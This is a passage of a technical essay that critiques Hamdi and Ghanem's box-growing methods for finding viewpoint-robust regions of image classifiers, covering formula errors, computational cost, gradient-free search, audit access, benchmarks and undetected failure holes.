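The gradient term has the opposite sign from the one in OIR_W, so it holds a bound back where the score falls. In the example, the box grows by 0.09° per step up to 30°, the exact edge of the strong region. Just beyond that edge, the score pushes the bound outwards with a strength of 0.9 and the gradient pushes it inwards with a strength of 1.8, so the search stops at 30° after about 335 steps.

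| Search from $u_0 = 0$, learning rate 0.1 | Reach after 800 steps | Resting point |
|---|---|---|
| Area alone ($\beta = 0$) | 48.5° | none |
| OIR_W, $\beta = 0.0009$ | 48.5° | none |
| OIR_W, $\beta = 0.01$ | 48.5° | 70° |
| OIR_B, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 48° | 68.1° |
| Trapezoid loss, no size penalty | 30° | 30° |

Hamdi and Ghanem mention "unsuccessful formulations" in the supplement, and this is probably one of them, since they tested all the others there. They don't explain how it failed. Judging by the formula, one weakness is that the loss contains only the scores at the two ends, so a failure between them doesn't affect it. A small dip with steep sides could also stop the box early. Still, on this profile the formulation finds the strong region a tester would want, and neither OIR method does.

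### Several parameters

With $n$ parameters, OIR_W uses the score and the gradient at each of the $2^n$ corners. At a corner $d$, let $\sigma_i$ be $+1$ if the corner is at the upper bound of parameter $i$ and $-1$ if it is at the lower bound. The outward slope along the diagonal of the box is

$$g(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, r_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(d),$$

where $r_i$ is again the width in parameter $i$. Let $\bar f_k$ and $\bar g_k$ be the average score and the average diagonal slope at the corners of the face at $b_k$, and let $\bar f_k'$ and $\bar g_k'$ be the averages on the opposite face. The updates are then

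$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} \approx \frac{1}{2}\Big(\prod_{i\neq k} r_i\Big)\big[\beta\,\bar g_k + \beta\,\bar f_k' - \gamma_n \bar f_k\big],$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} \approx \frac{1}{2}\Big(\prod_{i\neq k} r_i\Big)\big[\gamma_n \bar f_k' - \beta\,\bar f_k - \beta\,\bar g_k'\big],$$

with $\gamma_n = 2 - \beta(2n-1)$. Setting $n = 1$ gives back the earlier formulas.

Hamdi and Ghanem require $\gamma_n$ to be positive so that a high score at a bound pushes that bound outwards. This means $\beta < 2/(2n-1)$. (The last line of their derivation has $2n-2$ in the denominator, which would mean dividing by zero with one parameter.) But this condition isn't strict enough, because the score on the opposite face pushes the bound the other way. On a constant score $c$, the bracket for $b_k$ equals $-2(1-n\beta)c$, so the box grows only if $\beta < 1/n$. With two parameters and $\beta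 = 0.6$, the published condition holds, but the box shrinks even for a perfect network.

At $\beta = 0.0009$ the stricter condition allows more than 1,100 parameters. OIR_B with $\alpha = 0.05$ fails at 15 or more parameters, so OIR_W is safer here, although no tester could evaluate $2^{1100}$ corners. According to the supplement, which gives no formula, the choice of $\beta$ depends on the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the score. In the valley calculation, for example, $\beta$ has to be larger when the far side of the valley is gentler.

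The paper has two more slips that matter to anyone implementing the method. The general formula appears to swap the cross terms (the slopes in the other parameters), so each bound uses the cross terms from the opposite face. The supplement's formulas for two parameters drop a factor of one half from the gradient term between one line and the next.

### One slope per corner

A backward pass returns $n$ slopes at each corner, which OIR_W uses only to compute a single number, $g(d)$. Each corner lies on $n$ faces, one for each parameter, and the same $g(d)$ enters the update for every face.

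Consider the box from 40° to 80° in azimuth and from 20° to 45° in elevation. Suppose that at the corner (80°, 45°) the score changes by −0.05 per degree of azimuth and by 0.02 per degree of elevation. Then

$$g = 40 \times (-0.05) + 25 \times 0.02 = -1.5.$$

A corner with slopes of −0.0375 and 0 has the same $g$, so the search would treat the two corners identically.

To estimate a slope in a single direction, a tester needs only one more forward pass, at a point a short distance away. For the diagonal, the natural point to choose is

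$$q_i = d_i + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma_i\, r_i, \qquad g(d) \approx \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\big[f(q) - f(d)\big].$$

In the example with $\alpha = 0.05$, this point is (81°, 45.625°). The score there is lower by $0.05 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 0.625 = 0.0375$, and multiplying by $2/\alpha = 40$ recovers the slope of −1.5. OIR_B, the black-box method, puts its outer corner at the same point, so it already measures the quantity that OIR_W needs a backward pass to compute.

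The estimate is exact where the score is linear between the two points. Otherwise its error is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, so a tester can reduce it by moving the outer corner closer, until rounding errors in the scores become the larger problem. The distance can also help. In the one-parameter example, OIR_B stops 1.9° short of the valley because the outer edge of its band reaches the far side before the bound does.

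The two methods weight this slope differently. OIR_B is the case $\beta = \alpha$, so with Hamdi and Ghanem's settings its effective $\beta$ is 0.05, about 56 times the 0.0009 they use for OIR_W. This is why OIR_B stops near the valley in the example and OIR_W goes through it. A black-box tester who wants OIR_W's behaviour can keep the outer corners and set $\mu$ to 56.

Hamdi and Ghanem apply the trapezoid rule to the inner and outer faces before letting the band shrink. If the band shrinks first, the cross terms vanish, and $\bar g_k$ becomes $r_k$ times the average of $\partial f/\partial u_k$ alone. Each bound then depends only on slopes in its own parameter, which is more sensible. With the published formula, azimuth slopes can move the elevation bounds even when the score depends on azimuth but not on elevation.

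This corrected version and the trapezoid loss both use all $n$ slopes at a corner, each for a different bound. A black-box tester would therefore need $n$ extra forward passes per corner rather than one. Depending on how much compute it takes, a backward pass would then have a real advantage when there are many parameters, which it does not have in OIR_W as published.

### Are the regions better?

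Hamdi and Ghanem say that using gradients improves the quality of the regions. Their evidence consists of pictures: boxes drawn on score maps, plots of the bounds as they move, and renderings of objects from inside the boxes. Both OIR methods produce larger boxes, which supports using the outer band but doesn't show whether the gradient improves on the black-box version. The paper's summary of the methods describes OIR_B and OIR_W as able to detect the same things.

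The most persuasive plots show both OIR methods reaching the same bounds from different starting angles after 500 steps. The gradient could be holding the bounds in a valley, but a simpler possibility is that they have stalled. Where the score is 0.001, a search for area alone moves a bound by 0.0001 units per step, or 0.05 units in 500 steps, which would look like convergence on a plot. The plots don't include a search with $\beta = 0$, so they don't show which explanation is right.

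The main numerical result, the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio, doesn't separate the methods either. It is the average size of the boxes found as a share of the whole parameter space, and ResNet50's is 16.79%. Hamdi and Ghanem calculate it by averaging the sizes from the naive method, OIR_B and OIR_W, so a reader can't recover any one method's contribution.

The experiments were large enough for a proper comparison, since four networks, 100 shapes and four starting points make 1,600 boxes for each method. Reporting the mean score, variance and volume of those boxes by method would have shown whether OIR_W's were better than OIR_B's. Isolating the effect of the gradient would also have required giving the two methods the same effective $\beta$, running them until the bounds stopped moving, and including a search with $\beta = 0$. Without those runs, the claim that gradients improve the regions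 remains untested, and at the published settings the formulas give little reason to expect a difference.

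## What each method costs in passes, memory and access

All three box-growing searches evaluate the score at the corners of the box at every step. OIR_B also evaluates it at the outer corners, which doubles the count, and OIR_W adds a backward pass at each inner corner. The table gives the totals for Hamdi and Ghanem's 800 steps with one, two and eight scene parameters. The last row gives the total for scoring the whole parameter space on a grid, with 180 points for one parameter, a spacing of 3° for two, and 180 points per parameter for eight.

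| Method | Passes per step | Total, $n = 1$ | Total, $n = 2$ | Total, $n = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $2^n$ forward | 1,600 | 3,200 | 204,800 |
| OIR_B | $2^{n+1}$ forward | 3,200 | 6,400 | 409,600 |
| OIR_W | $2^n$ forward, $2^n$ backward | 1,600 + 1,600 | 3,200 + 3,200 | 204,800 + 204,800 |
| Grid | no steps, $N^n$ in all | 180 | about 4,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ |

With one parameter, mapping the full circle takes about a ninth of the computation that the most efficient search needs to grow a single box. With two parameters, the naive search needs slightly less computation than the map, and the other two searches need more. The map also shows every region, including those the tester had no reason to look for, so the small saving from growing only one box isn't worthwhile.

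The paper's 1,600 boxes per method required about 20.5 million forward passes and 5.1 million backward passes, whereas the maps for the same shapes and networks took 1.6 million forward passes. Hamdi and Ghanem could have run the searches on the finished maps by interpolating between grid points, without evaluating the networks again, but they would have missed any feature narrower than 3°.

With eight parameters, the comparison reverses. If a computer scores 1,000 images per second (an assumed speed), the naive search takes under four minutes and the grid about 35 million years. But the time box growth takes is still exponential in $n$, because each extra parameter doubles the number of corners. At the same speed, 800 steps of the naive search would take ten days with 20 parameters and 27 years with 30. Hamdi and Ghanem say their approach scales well with dimension, which is true only compared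 with a grid.

The number of passes grows exponentially because the method visits every corner. A tester could instead use a random sample of corners, since the updates use average scores over the corners of each face, which a sample can estimate. With 100 random corners per step, each face gets about 50, and the standard error of its average score is at most about 0.07 for any $n$. Sampling would take fewer passes with seven or more parameters, though the bounds would fluctuate slightly from step to step.

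The 800-step figure also doesn't carry over to other values of $n$, because each slope in the update contains the product of the box's other widths. Suppose the search works in degrees, with two parameters and a constant score of 0.9. An OIR_B box then widens by about 16% per step, so a square that starts 0.1° wide is 60° wide after 43 steps, or 344 passes. A tester who stopped as soon as the bounds settled might therefore get a box in fewer passes than the map takes, but at a width of 60° each bound moves almost 5° per step and could jump over a narrow valley.

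With eight parameters, the product contains seven widths. If each width is 0.1°, the product is $10^{-7}$ and the box would hardly move in 800 steps. If each is 10°, the product is $10^7$ and a single step would move the bounds far outside the parameter space. The totals in the last column therefore assume that the tester divides each slope by this product, which changes how fast the bounds move but not where they stop.

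### The price of a backward pass

Comparing OIR_W with OIR_B requires a common unit, and the natural one is the forward pass. Most of the work in a network consists of multiplying by weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs has a matrix $W$ of 500,000 weights, and the forward pass computes $y = Wx$ with one multiplication per weight. In the backward pass, the layer receives $\delta$, the gradient of the score with respect to its outputs. *Know What You Need* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, gives the two products that follow from it in general form. For this layer they are

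$$W^\top \delta \;\;\text{(gradient for the inputs)}, \qquad \delta\, x^\top \;\;\text{(gradient for the weights)}.$$

The backward pass can compute two products for this layer, each taking another 500,000 multiplications. The first carries the gradient back to the previous layer, and the second determines how the weights should change. Training needs both, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, on top of the original forward pass. A tester who leaves the weights alone needs only the first product, which reduces the backward pass to about the computation of one forward pass. Software set up for training also computes the weight gradients unless the tester switches them off. Transformers need slightly more computation because their attention layers multiply pairs of matrices that both depend on the image, and the backward pass needs a product for each matrix.

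General theorems also bound the number of operations needed to compute a gradient, but their constants need careful interpretation. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, includes a theorem he proved with Kim and Cherkassky in 1984. The theorem is that if a program computes a function in $T$ elementary operations, another program can compute the function and its entire gradient in at most $CT$ operations, where $C$ doesn't depend on the number of inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Wolfe (1982) and cites Griewank's 1989 account.

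Baur and Strassen's 1983 theorem gives a factor of 3, but as Gasnikov and colleagues point out, it counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. A tester treats the weights as constants, so this version of the theorem leaves out nearly all the network's computation. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the theorem for polynomials with a factor of 5, measured by the size of the circuit that computes them.

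*On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the bound to functions with kinks, which include networks built from ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero). Its formula also shows where a constant like 5 comes from. Multiplying two varying numbers takes one operation in the forward pass. The backward pass adds one multiplication and one addition for each number, for a total of five operations.

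Measured ratios vary more than the layer-by-layer count suggests. They include the forward pass, so the count predicts about 2 for an input gradient and 3 for a training gradient. *DiffSharp* (2015), which presents a software library for computing derivatives, gives 3 as the typical upper limit and shows the ratio approaching 2 on a standard test function as the number of inputs grows. In *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022), Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to 10 and warn that it depends heavily on the program. Image classifiers are probably near the low end, because they spend most of their time on large matrix products and little on bookkeeping.

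### Memory

During a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer's. If a backward pass will follow, it has to keep them, and according to *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) the memory they use grows linearly with the network's depth. ResNet50's first layer, for example, outputs 64 maps of 112 by 112 values, or 3.2 MB per image at four bytes per value. Processing all 256 corners of an eight-parameter box together would take 822 MB for this layer alone, although the tester can split them into smaller batches.

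A tester also needs less memory than someone training the network. The product $W^\top \delta$ doesn't contain $x$, so a layer's inputs are needed only for the weight gradients. For the input gradient, the software only has to store what the nonlinear units did. For a ReLU unit, this takes one bit, which records whether the unit let the value through or replaced it with zero. Software that stores only these bits would reduce the 3.2 MB to 0.1 MB.

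If memory still runs out, the tester can use checkpointing, which keeps the values of a few layers and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. *Know What You Need* describes the recomputation as a second forward pass. With checkpointing, a corner in OIR_W takes the equivalent of about three forward passes instead of about two.

### Slopes without a backward pass

Forward-mode differentiation needs no backward pass. The tester chooses a direction in the input space, and the software computes each value in the network along with how fast it changes as the input moves in that direction. If the inputs of the example layer change at the rates $\dot{x}$, its outputs change at the rates $W\dot{x}$, which takes one more product of the same size to compute. A single run gives the score and its exact slope in the chosen direction, using about as much computation as two forward passes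 and without storing earlier layers. Baydin and colleagues put the typical amount of computation at one to three times that of running the program alone.

Forward mode computes the slope along a direction the tester chooses. This is enough for OIR_W, which reduces the gradient at each corner to a single slope along the diagonal of the box. Forward mode saves memory, but it still requires access to the network and the renderer because the software has to run its modified arithmetic inside both.

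| Search | Cost per corner, in forward passes | Memory for earlier layers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | no | scores |
| OIR_B | 2 | no | scores |
| OIR_W, input gradient only | about 2 | yes | gradients |
| OIR_W, weight gradients as well | about 3 | yes | gradients |
| OIR_W, input gradient with checkpointing | about 3 | reduced | gradients |
| OIR_W, forward mode | about 2 | no | gradients |

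OIR_W therefore takes about as much computation as OIR_B, or about 50% more if the tester leaves the weight gradients on. The extra access it needs adds almost nothing, because OIR_B's outer corner already gives a good approximation of the diagonal slope.

The backward pass has an advantage, however, for the trapezoid loss and the corrected version of OIR_W, which use all $n$ slopes at each corner. Forward mode needs a separate direction for each parameter, and *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) rules it out for neural components because the computation grows linearly with the number of parameters. Estimating the slopes from scores takes three forward passes per corner with two parameters and nine with eight, compared with the equivalent of about two when using a backward pass. With eight parameters, 800 steps therefore take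 1.84 million forward passes instead of the equivalent of about 410,000.

### Searches over pixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At each step, a typical white-box attack changes all of them slightly in the direction that most reduces the score of the correct class, which it can find with one forward and one backward pass. A tester who sees only scores can estimate that direction by changing each value in turn, which takes 150,529 forward passes. At 1,000 images per second, one step then takes about two and a half minutes instead of two milliseconds, and an attack of 100 steps takes about 15 million passes.

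The estimated slope is also less accurate. As Gasnikov and colleagues explain, a small change in the input makes rounding errors worse, while a large one moves the estimate away from the true slope, so no size of change removes the error completely.

A cheaper estimate changes all the inputs at once in a random direction $v$, whose components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator is

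$$g = \frac{f(x + \mu v) - f(x)}{\mu}\, v,$$

where $\mu$ is a small step size. The fraction is the slope in the direction $v$, and multiplying by $v$ turns it back into a vector. This takes only two forward passes for any number of inputs.

At the corner in the earlier example, the slopes are −0.05 in azimuth and 0.02 in elevation. For $v = (1, 1)$ the slope is −0.03, so the estimate is (−0.03, −0.03). For $v = (1, -1)$ the slope is −0.07, so the estimate is (−0.07, 0.07). Neither estimate is close to the gradient, (−0.05, 0.02), but their average equals it exactly. The opposite directions, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, give the same two estimates. Baydin and colleagues prove that the average equals the gradient for any number of inputs when the slope is exact, as it is in forward mode. With finite steps and normally distributed directions, the average is the gradient of a slightly blurred version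 of $f$.

The estimate is noisy, with an average squared length roughly $n$ times that of the gradient. With 150,528 inputs, a typical estimate is about 388 times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of it points in irrelevant directions. Averaging over $k$ directions divides the squared noise by $k$, so the noise shrinks to the size of the gradient only after about $n$ directions. That takes more passes than changing each pixel value in turn.

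A search doesn't have to average before it moves, however. It can take many small steps and let the errors cancel along the way. Nesterov and Spokoiny worked out how much this costs, in a 2011 preprint that Gasnikov and colleagues describe in detail. For a smooth convex function (one shaped like a bowl), let $R$ be the distance from the start to the minimum, $L$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and $\varepsilon$ the required accuracy. The numbers of evaluations grow as

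$$\frac{L R^2}{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{(gradients)}, \qquad \frac{n\,L R^2}{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{(function values)}.$$

So the lack of a gradient slows the search by a factor of $n$, up to a constant. The accelerated versions of both methods also differ by a factor of $n$. For functions with kinks, the original bound for searches using function values grew as $n^2$, and later work reduced it to $n$.

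A cleverer search might conceivably avoid this factor. Duchi and colleagues proved in 2015 that none can in a setting where each query returns a pair of noisy values, but Gasnikov and colleagues caution that the proof doesn't apply when the values are exact, as they usually are for a network. They cite a 2026 preprint by Dorn and colleagues that settles the smooth case. Any method that uses exact values, including a randomised one, needs at least on the order of

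$$n \cdot \min\!\big(n,\ \sqrt{L R^2/\varepsilon}\,\big)$$

of them. Over a wide range of accuracies, this matches the accelerated method. The penalty is smaller if the total of all the changes to the inputs is known to be small, as when only a few inputs have to change much. In that case it falls to about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 388 for the image above.

These results are only a guide for neural networks, whose scores are not convex. They also concern the worst function in a class, and a particular network may be much easier. Gasnikov and colleagues mention MeZO, a method that fine-tunes language models using only forward passes. It works on models with about a billion weights, although the worst-case bound implies that it would be impractical at that size. They hypothesize that the score depends strongly on only a small number of directions. If the same is true of pixels, a black-box search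 could need far fewer forward passes than the factor of 150,528 implies.

### Measured losses

Recent experiments have found that working without gradients loses less than the theory would suggest, though none isolates the value of the gradient. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) searches for small changes to an image that make a vision-language model write a much longer caption, which wastes computing time. The search uses only the text and the probabilities of the output tokens. It estimates the gradient from $q$ random directions and their opposites, so 500 iterations take $1{,}000\,q$ queries per image. The paper compares this method with two attacks that use true gradients, NICGSlowdown and Verbose Images. The table gives the average increase in caption length on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

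| Model | Search from outputs | Better of the two gradient attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 128% | 122% |
| BLIP | 72% | 125% |
| GIT | 76% | 100% |
| Florence | 52% | 43% |

The output-only search is ahead on two models and clearly behind on the other two, but the conditions weren't equal. On Flamingo it changed the images by an average distance of 10.1, compared with 6.4 for Verbose Images, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more iterations than the gradient attacks.

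The attacks also had different objectives. The output-only search can reward caption length directly, but a gradient attack can't, because length is a whole number and has no useful gradient. When Wang and colleagues removed length from their objective, the increase on Flamingo fell from 128% to 35%, so much of the method's strength there may come from its objective rather than from how well it estimates gradients. The theoretical guarantee they cite for their estimator doesn't rule this out, because it limits the error in the gradient's length but not in its direction. A fairer test for robustness would give both searches the same objective (say, misclassification), the same limit on changes to the image and the same computing time.

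How much a tester loses without gradients also depends on which part of the gradient the test needs. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies images altered so that a privacy test wrongly identifies them as training data. The paper's detector measures the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels, which tends to be unusually small for such images. Gao, Zhou and colleagues report that versions using finite differences instead of true gradients are "slightly weaker but still effective".

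A small loss is plausible partly because the gradient's length is a single number. The average squared slope over random directions equals the squared length of the gradient. With 200 normally distributed directions, the relative error of this average is about 10%, whether the image has a hundred pixels or a million. Estimating a gradient's size from outputs alone therefore takes far fewer passes than estimating its direction.

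### A pipeline and permission

Computing gradients with respect to scene parameters, rather than estimating them, requires a differentiable renderer, and the results may still be inexact. Gasnikov and colleagues note that backpropagation cannot be used when a value comes from a physical measurement or someone else's simulation software, because there is no record of the operations that produced it.

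Gradients for the network alone are still of some use. A tester can turn the camera slightly, take a second picture, subtract the first picture from the second, multiply each pixel's change by its gradient, and add up the results. The sum approximates the change in the score. With $n$ parameters, such as camera angle, this takes $n$ extra pictures and one backward pass. Running the network on the extra pictures instead gives the changes directly and takes $n$ forward passes. The gradient saves computing time but requires just as many pictures, so it helps little when taking them is most of the work.

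Physical measurements are also usually noisy, which makes slopes harder to estimate from scores. Suppose the score varies by about 0.01 between photographs of the same scene. A slope estimated from two photographs 0.1° apart then has an error of about 0.14 per degree, nearly three times the size of the example's azimuth slope of −0.05. At 1° apart, the error falls to 0.014. OIR_B can tolerate this much noise because its outer band is 1° wide for a 40° box, but it couldn't if the tester narrowed the band to get closer to the true derivative.

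The other condition is permission. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for the claim in their title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines the contexts in which auditors need more. Black-box results are still the usual kind in third-party evaluations, and the paper notes that they have the advantage of being faithful to how the system behaves in practice.

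For robustness tests, whether an auditor needs gradients depends partly on the pass counts. An auditor who grows boxes over a few camera and lighting parameters has little reason to ask for gradients, because a search from scores takes about as many passes. Searching over pixels gives the auditor a strong reason to ask for them, especially if the developer limits the number of queries. Gradients from a different model are a poor substitute. When Wang and colleagues used the two gradient attacks to prepare images on other models and then tried them on the target, the average change in caption length on MS-COCO ranged from a 9% decrease to an 8% increase.

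A developer could meet the request without releasing the weights, by running the backward passes itself and returning only the input gradients. This carries some risk for the developer, because a gradient reveals more about the weights than a score does. In a purely linear model, the gradient of the output is the list of weights. The auditor has to trust that the gradients come from the model in use, but can check this with two ordinary queries. They can make a small random change to an image, use the gradient to predict how the score will change, and compare the prediction with the difference between the scores of the original and changed images.

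## Which strong regions, weak regions and holes each method detects

According to Hamdi and Ghanem's comparison table, the naive method finds only strong robust regions around the reference input, while OIR_B and OIR_W find both strong and weak ones. The paper never defines "strong" or "weak", but the stopping rules suggest what the words mean.

### Strong and weak regions

With one parameter, the naive box settles at a width proportional to the score. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a stretch with a score of 0.9 gets a box 9 units wide, a stretch at 0.3 gets 3 units, and a stretch at 0.05 gets half a unit. A region is strong if its score is high enough for the penalty to leave a box of noticeable size. In a weak region the network still recognises the object, but the score is so low that the penalty leaves only a very narrow box. The change from strong to weak is gradual, and where it happens depends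 on $\lambda$.

The invented score profile from the earlier sections has a weak region between 40° and 60°, where the score is 0.3. Starting from 50°, the naive method returns a box from 48.5° to 51.5°, which covers 15% of the weak region. It covers the same share of the strong region when it starts from 0°. The method therefore does equally badly on both regions of this profile, and the description "finds only strong regions" refers to absolute size.

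OIR_B has no penalty on size, so a low score slows the growth of its box but doesn't stop it. After 800 steps from 50°, the box runs from about 9° to 68°. It covers the whole weak region, but also 21° of the strong region and most of the slope leading down to the failure at 70°. Its mean score is about 0.55. A tester who saw only the two bounds couldn't tell that the box contains a weak region, or where that region starts or ends.

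With the published $\beta$, OIR_W returns almost the same box, from about 4° to 68°. OIR_B finds its box using only scores, so the gain over the naive method comes from the changed objective, not the gradient.

Weak regions also fail the paper's own definition of robustness by a wide margin, even where the network always gives the right answer.

With two parameters, the distinction between the naive method and OIR_B nearly disappears, because a naive square keeps growing at any score above $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the naive square's width increases by 16% per step in a region with a score of 0.9 and by 4% in a region with a score of 0.3, compared with 16% and 5% for OIR_B. The methods move in opposite directions only at scores below 0.1, where the naive square shrinks and the OIR_B square keeps growing. The correct class can still be the top answer at such a low score because ImageNet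 has 1,000 classes, but "weak" would then cover a much narrower range of scores than it does with one parameter.

### The region-size benchmark

Hamdi and Ghanem's benchmark, published at a 2020 workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision, covers 100 shapes from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. The shapes come from ten classes, including aeroplanes, bathtubs, chairs, cups and toilets. For each shape and network, they grew boxes from the same four starting points. The table shows the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio (the average box size as a share of the 360° by 100° space) and the width of a square with the same area.

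| Network | Average region, share of the space | Square of equal area | ImageNet top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 78° wide | 23.85% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 59° wide | 30.98% |
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 57° wide | 43.45% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 53° wide | 22.55% |

InceptionV3 makes the fewest errors on ImageNet and has the smallest regions, while AlexNet makes nearly twice as many errors and has slightly larger regions. Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that semantic robustness doesn't necessarily follow accuracy, and that testers should measure it separately. Their comparison shows that a more accurate network can have smaller regions, but four networks are too few to show how often this happens.

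Hamdi and Ghanem used a ResNet to choose the shapes, which makes ResNet50's lead less certain. They accepted a shape only if the ResNet's score, averaged over the whole space, reached 0.1. This excluded any chair that the ResNet recognised from almost no angles, even if VGG-11 recognised it from most, but a chair with the opposite results could be included. It is unclear how much this helped ResNet50. The selection doesn't affect the order of the other three networks, but they are within two percentage points of each other, and the paper gives no measure of spread.

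The percentages also need a different yardstick from 100%. Most of the boxes were squares, according to the supplement, and a square that stays within the 100° range of elevation can fill at most 27.8% of the space. Measured against that limit, ResNet50 reached about 60% of what was possible. (Nothing in the pseudocode stops a box from growing past the limits of the range, so some boxes may have done so.)

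The benchmark mixes the three searches together and measures only the size of each box. A box counts in full even if it contains a large failure, so a search that overlooks failures raises a network's result.

All four networks date from 2015 or earlier, and no one seems to have published region sizes for a current model. More recent studies measure how much performance falls when the view changes. *Not all Views are Created Equal* used 8,200 household products, each rendered from 72 angles 5° apart. For every view, it measured how much a model's internal features change when the camera shifts to a neighbouring view, and it labelled the 3% of views with the largest change "unstable". It divided these into accidental views, which hide the object's shape, and unusual views, which are probably rare in the training data. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each model's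 features.

| Model | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% |
| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |

Without this extra training, CLIP was much worse at picking from the category names. Its top five choices included the right name for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unusual ones and 3.0% of accidental ones.

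*AnyCamVLA* (2026) gives the most recent figure, which is for robots. It cites tests on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark in which success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% when the testers changed the camera. The models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, so a robot may fail because the model gets an object's position wrong, even if it identifies the object correctly. Networks are clearly still sensitive to viewpoint, as they were in 2015. But a success rate averaged over changed cameras doesn't show how far a camera can move before the robot fails, which a region would show.

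### Holes in the maps

In Hamdi and Ghanem's maps of each network, InceptionV3 has areas of very high confidence with sudden failures in the middle, which they call semantic traps. The traps are more obvious for complicated shapes such as a chair than for a cup. They say that more confident networks tend to have these traps, and suggest that the cause could lie in the architecture, training or data.

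Some holes appear in several networks. Hamdi and Ghanem take this as a sign of bias in ImageNet, on which all four networks were trained, and average the maps across networks to find angles that its photographs probably leave out. The argument is reasonable, but the object's geometry could produce the same pattern. A cup seen from directly above looks like a circle, and any network may have trouble recognizing it, even after training on many such pictures.

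*Not all Views are Created Equal* measured the agreement between its nine models by dividing the number of views that two models both put in a category by the number that either model put there. The average was 0.52 for accidental views and only 0.12 for unusual ones, so models share many more of the failures that geometry explains. This weakens the inference that a shared hole comes from a gap in the data, but doesn't refute it, because the nine models had different training data, and networks that all learned from ImageNet could well share its gaps. Looking at renderings from inside a hole would often show which explanation is right, because a person can see whether the object is still recognisable.

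### Why searches from the corners miss holes

Whether box growth can detect a hole depends on the number of parameters. With one parameter, each end of the box moves out to its final position in steps of at most 0.1°, so it enters any hole on the way and slows down or stops there. With two parameters, the search only tests points along the four lines that the box's corners trace, so it can miss a hole between them.

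Suppose a square box grows evenly from the origin until it reaches 30 units each way. The network scores 0.99 everywhere except in a disc of radius 5 centred on (15, 0), where it fails completely. The nearest corners to the disc are at $(t, t)$ and $(t, -t)$, and their distance from its centre is

$$\sqrt{(t-15)^2 + t^2}.$$

The closest any corner comes to the disc's centre is 10.6 units, at $t = 7.5$, which is 5.6 units from the disc's edge. The outer corners that OIR_B adds are on the same diagonals, so they miss the disc too. The finished box contains a failure that no evaluation sampled.

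Gradients at the corners don't help, because the score is level along the diagonals and every gradient there is zero. A gradient could reveal the disc only if the score began to fall more than 5.6 units outside it. This is unlikely in InceptionV3's maps, where the traps have sharp edges.

Random sampling finds this hole easily. The disc has an area of 78.5 and the box an area of 3,600, so one random point lands in the disc with probability 2.18%. The number of points $N$ needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit follows from

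$$1 - (1 - 0.0218)^N \ge 0.95,$$

which gives $N = 136$. The naive search already takes 3,200 forward passes with two parameters, so this check adds about 4%. It needs only the predicted labels. With access to scores, the same sample would also show that the box fails the definition, because its true mean is 0.968 and its variance 0.021.

A regular grid does slightly better here. If the tester divides the box into 9 by 9 cells and evaluates the centre of each, every point in the box is within 4.7 units of a centre. The 81 passes are therefore certain to find the hole if it is a disc with a radius of at least 5. For a radius of 1, the grid needs 1,849 passes and random sampling about 3,400.

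Once a sample has hit the hole, the tester has the missing starting point and can grow a box on $1 - f$ to measure the hole. From the disc's centre, the naive search with $\lambda = 0.1$ grows the box until its corners reach the disc's edge, and the box then stays between 7 and 8 units wide. This understates the hole's width of 10 units but locates the hole correctly.

With more parameters, a hole of the same radius becomes very hard to hit. In eight dimensions, a ball of radius 5 fills about one part in 100 million of a box 60 units wide, so uniform sampling would need over 300 million passes for the same 95% chance of hitting it. Finding failures this rare requires other methods.

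### Flagging weak points

Box growth starts from one reference input, but a tester with thousands of images may first want to know which are worth examining. Zhong and colleagues built two tools for this, DeepRobust-B and DeepRobust-W. They define an image's neighbours as copies rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction. An image's neighbour accuracy is the share of these copies, together with the original, that the network classifies correctly. They call an image a weak point if its neighbour accuracy is below a cutoff of 0.75 or 0.50.

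(They also call the neighbourhood of a weak point a weak region. This is almost the opposite of a weak region in box growth, where the network still gives the right answer.)

The experiments used three architectures, each trained on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 (photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), for a total of nine pairs of model and dataset. Weak points were common. The CIFAR-10 networks classify about 90% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 42% of those images have a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% have one below 0.50.

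DeepRobust-B is the black-box tool. It makes 15 random neighbours of a test image, collects the predicted labels and computes how concentrated they are:

$$S = \sum_i p_i^2,$$

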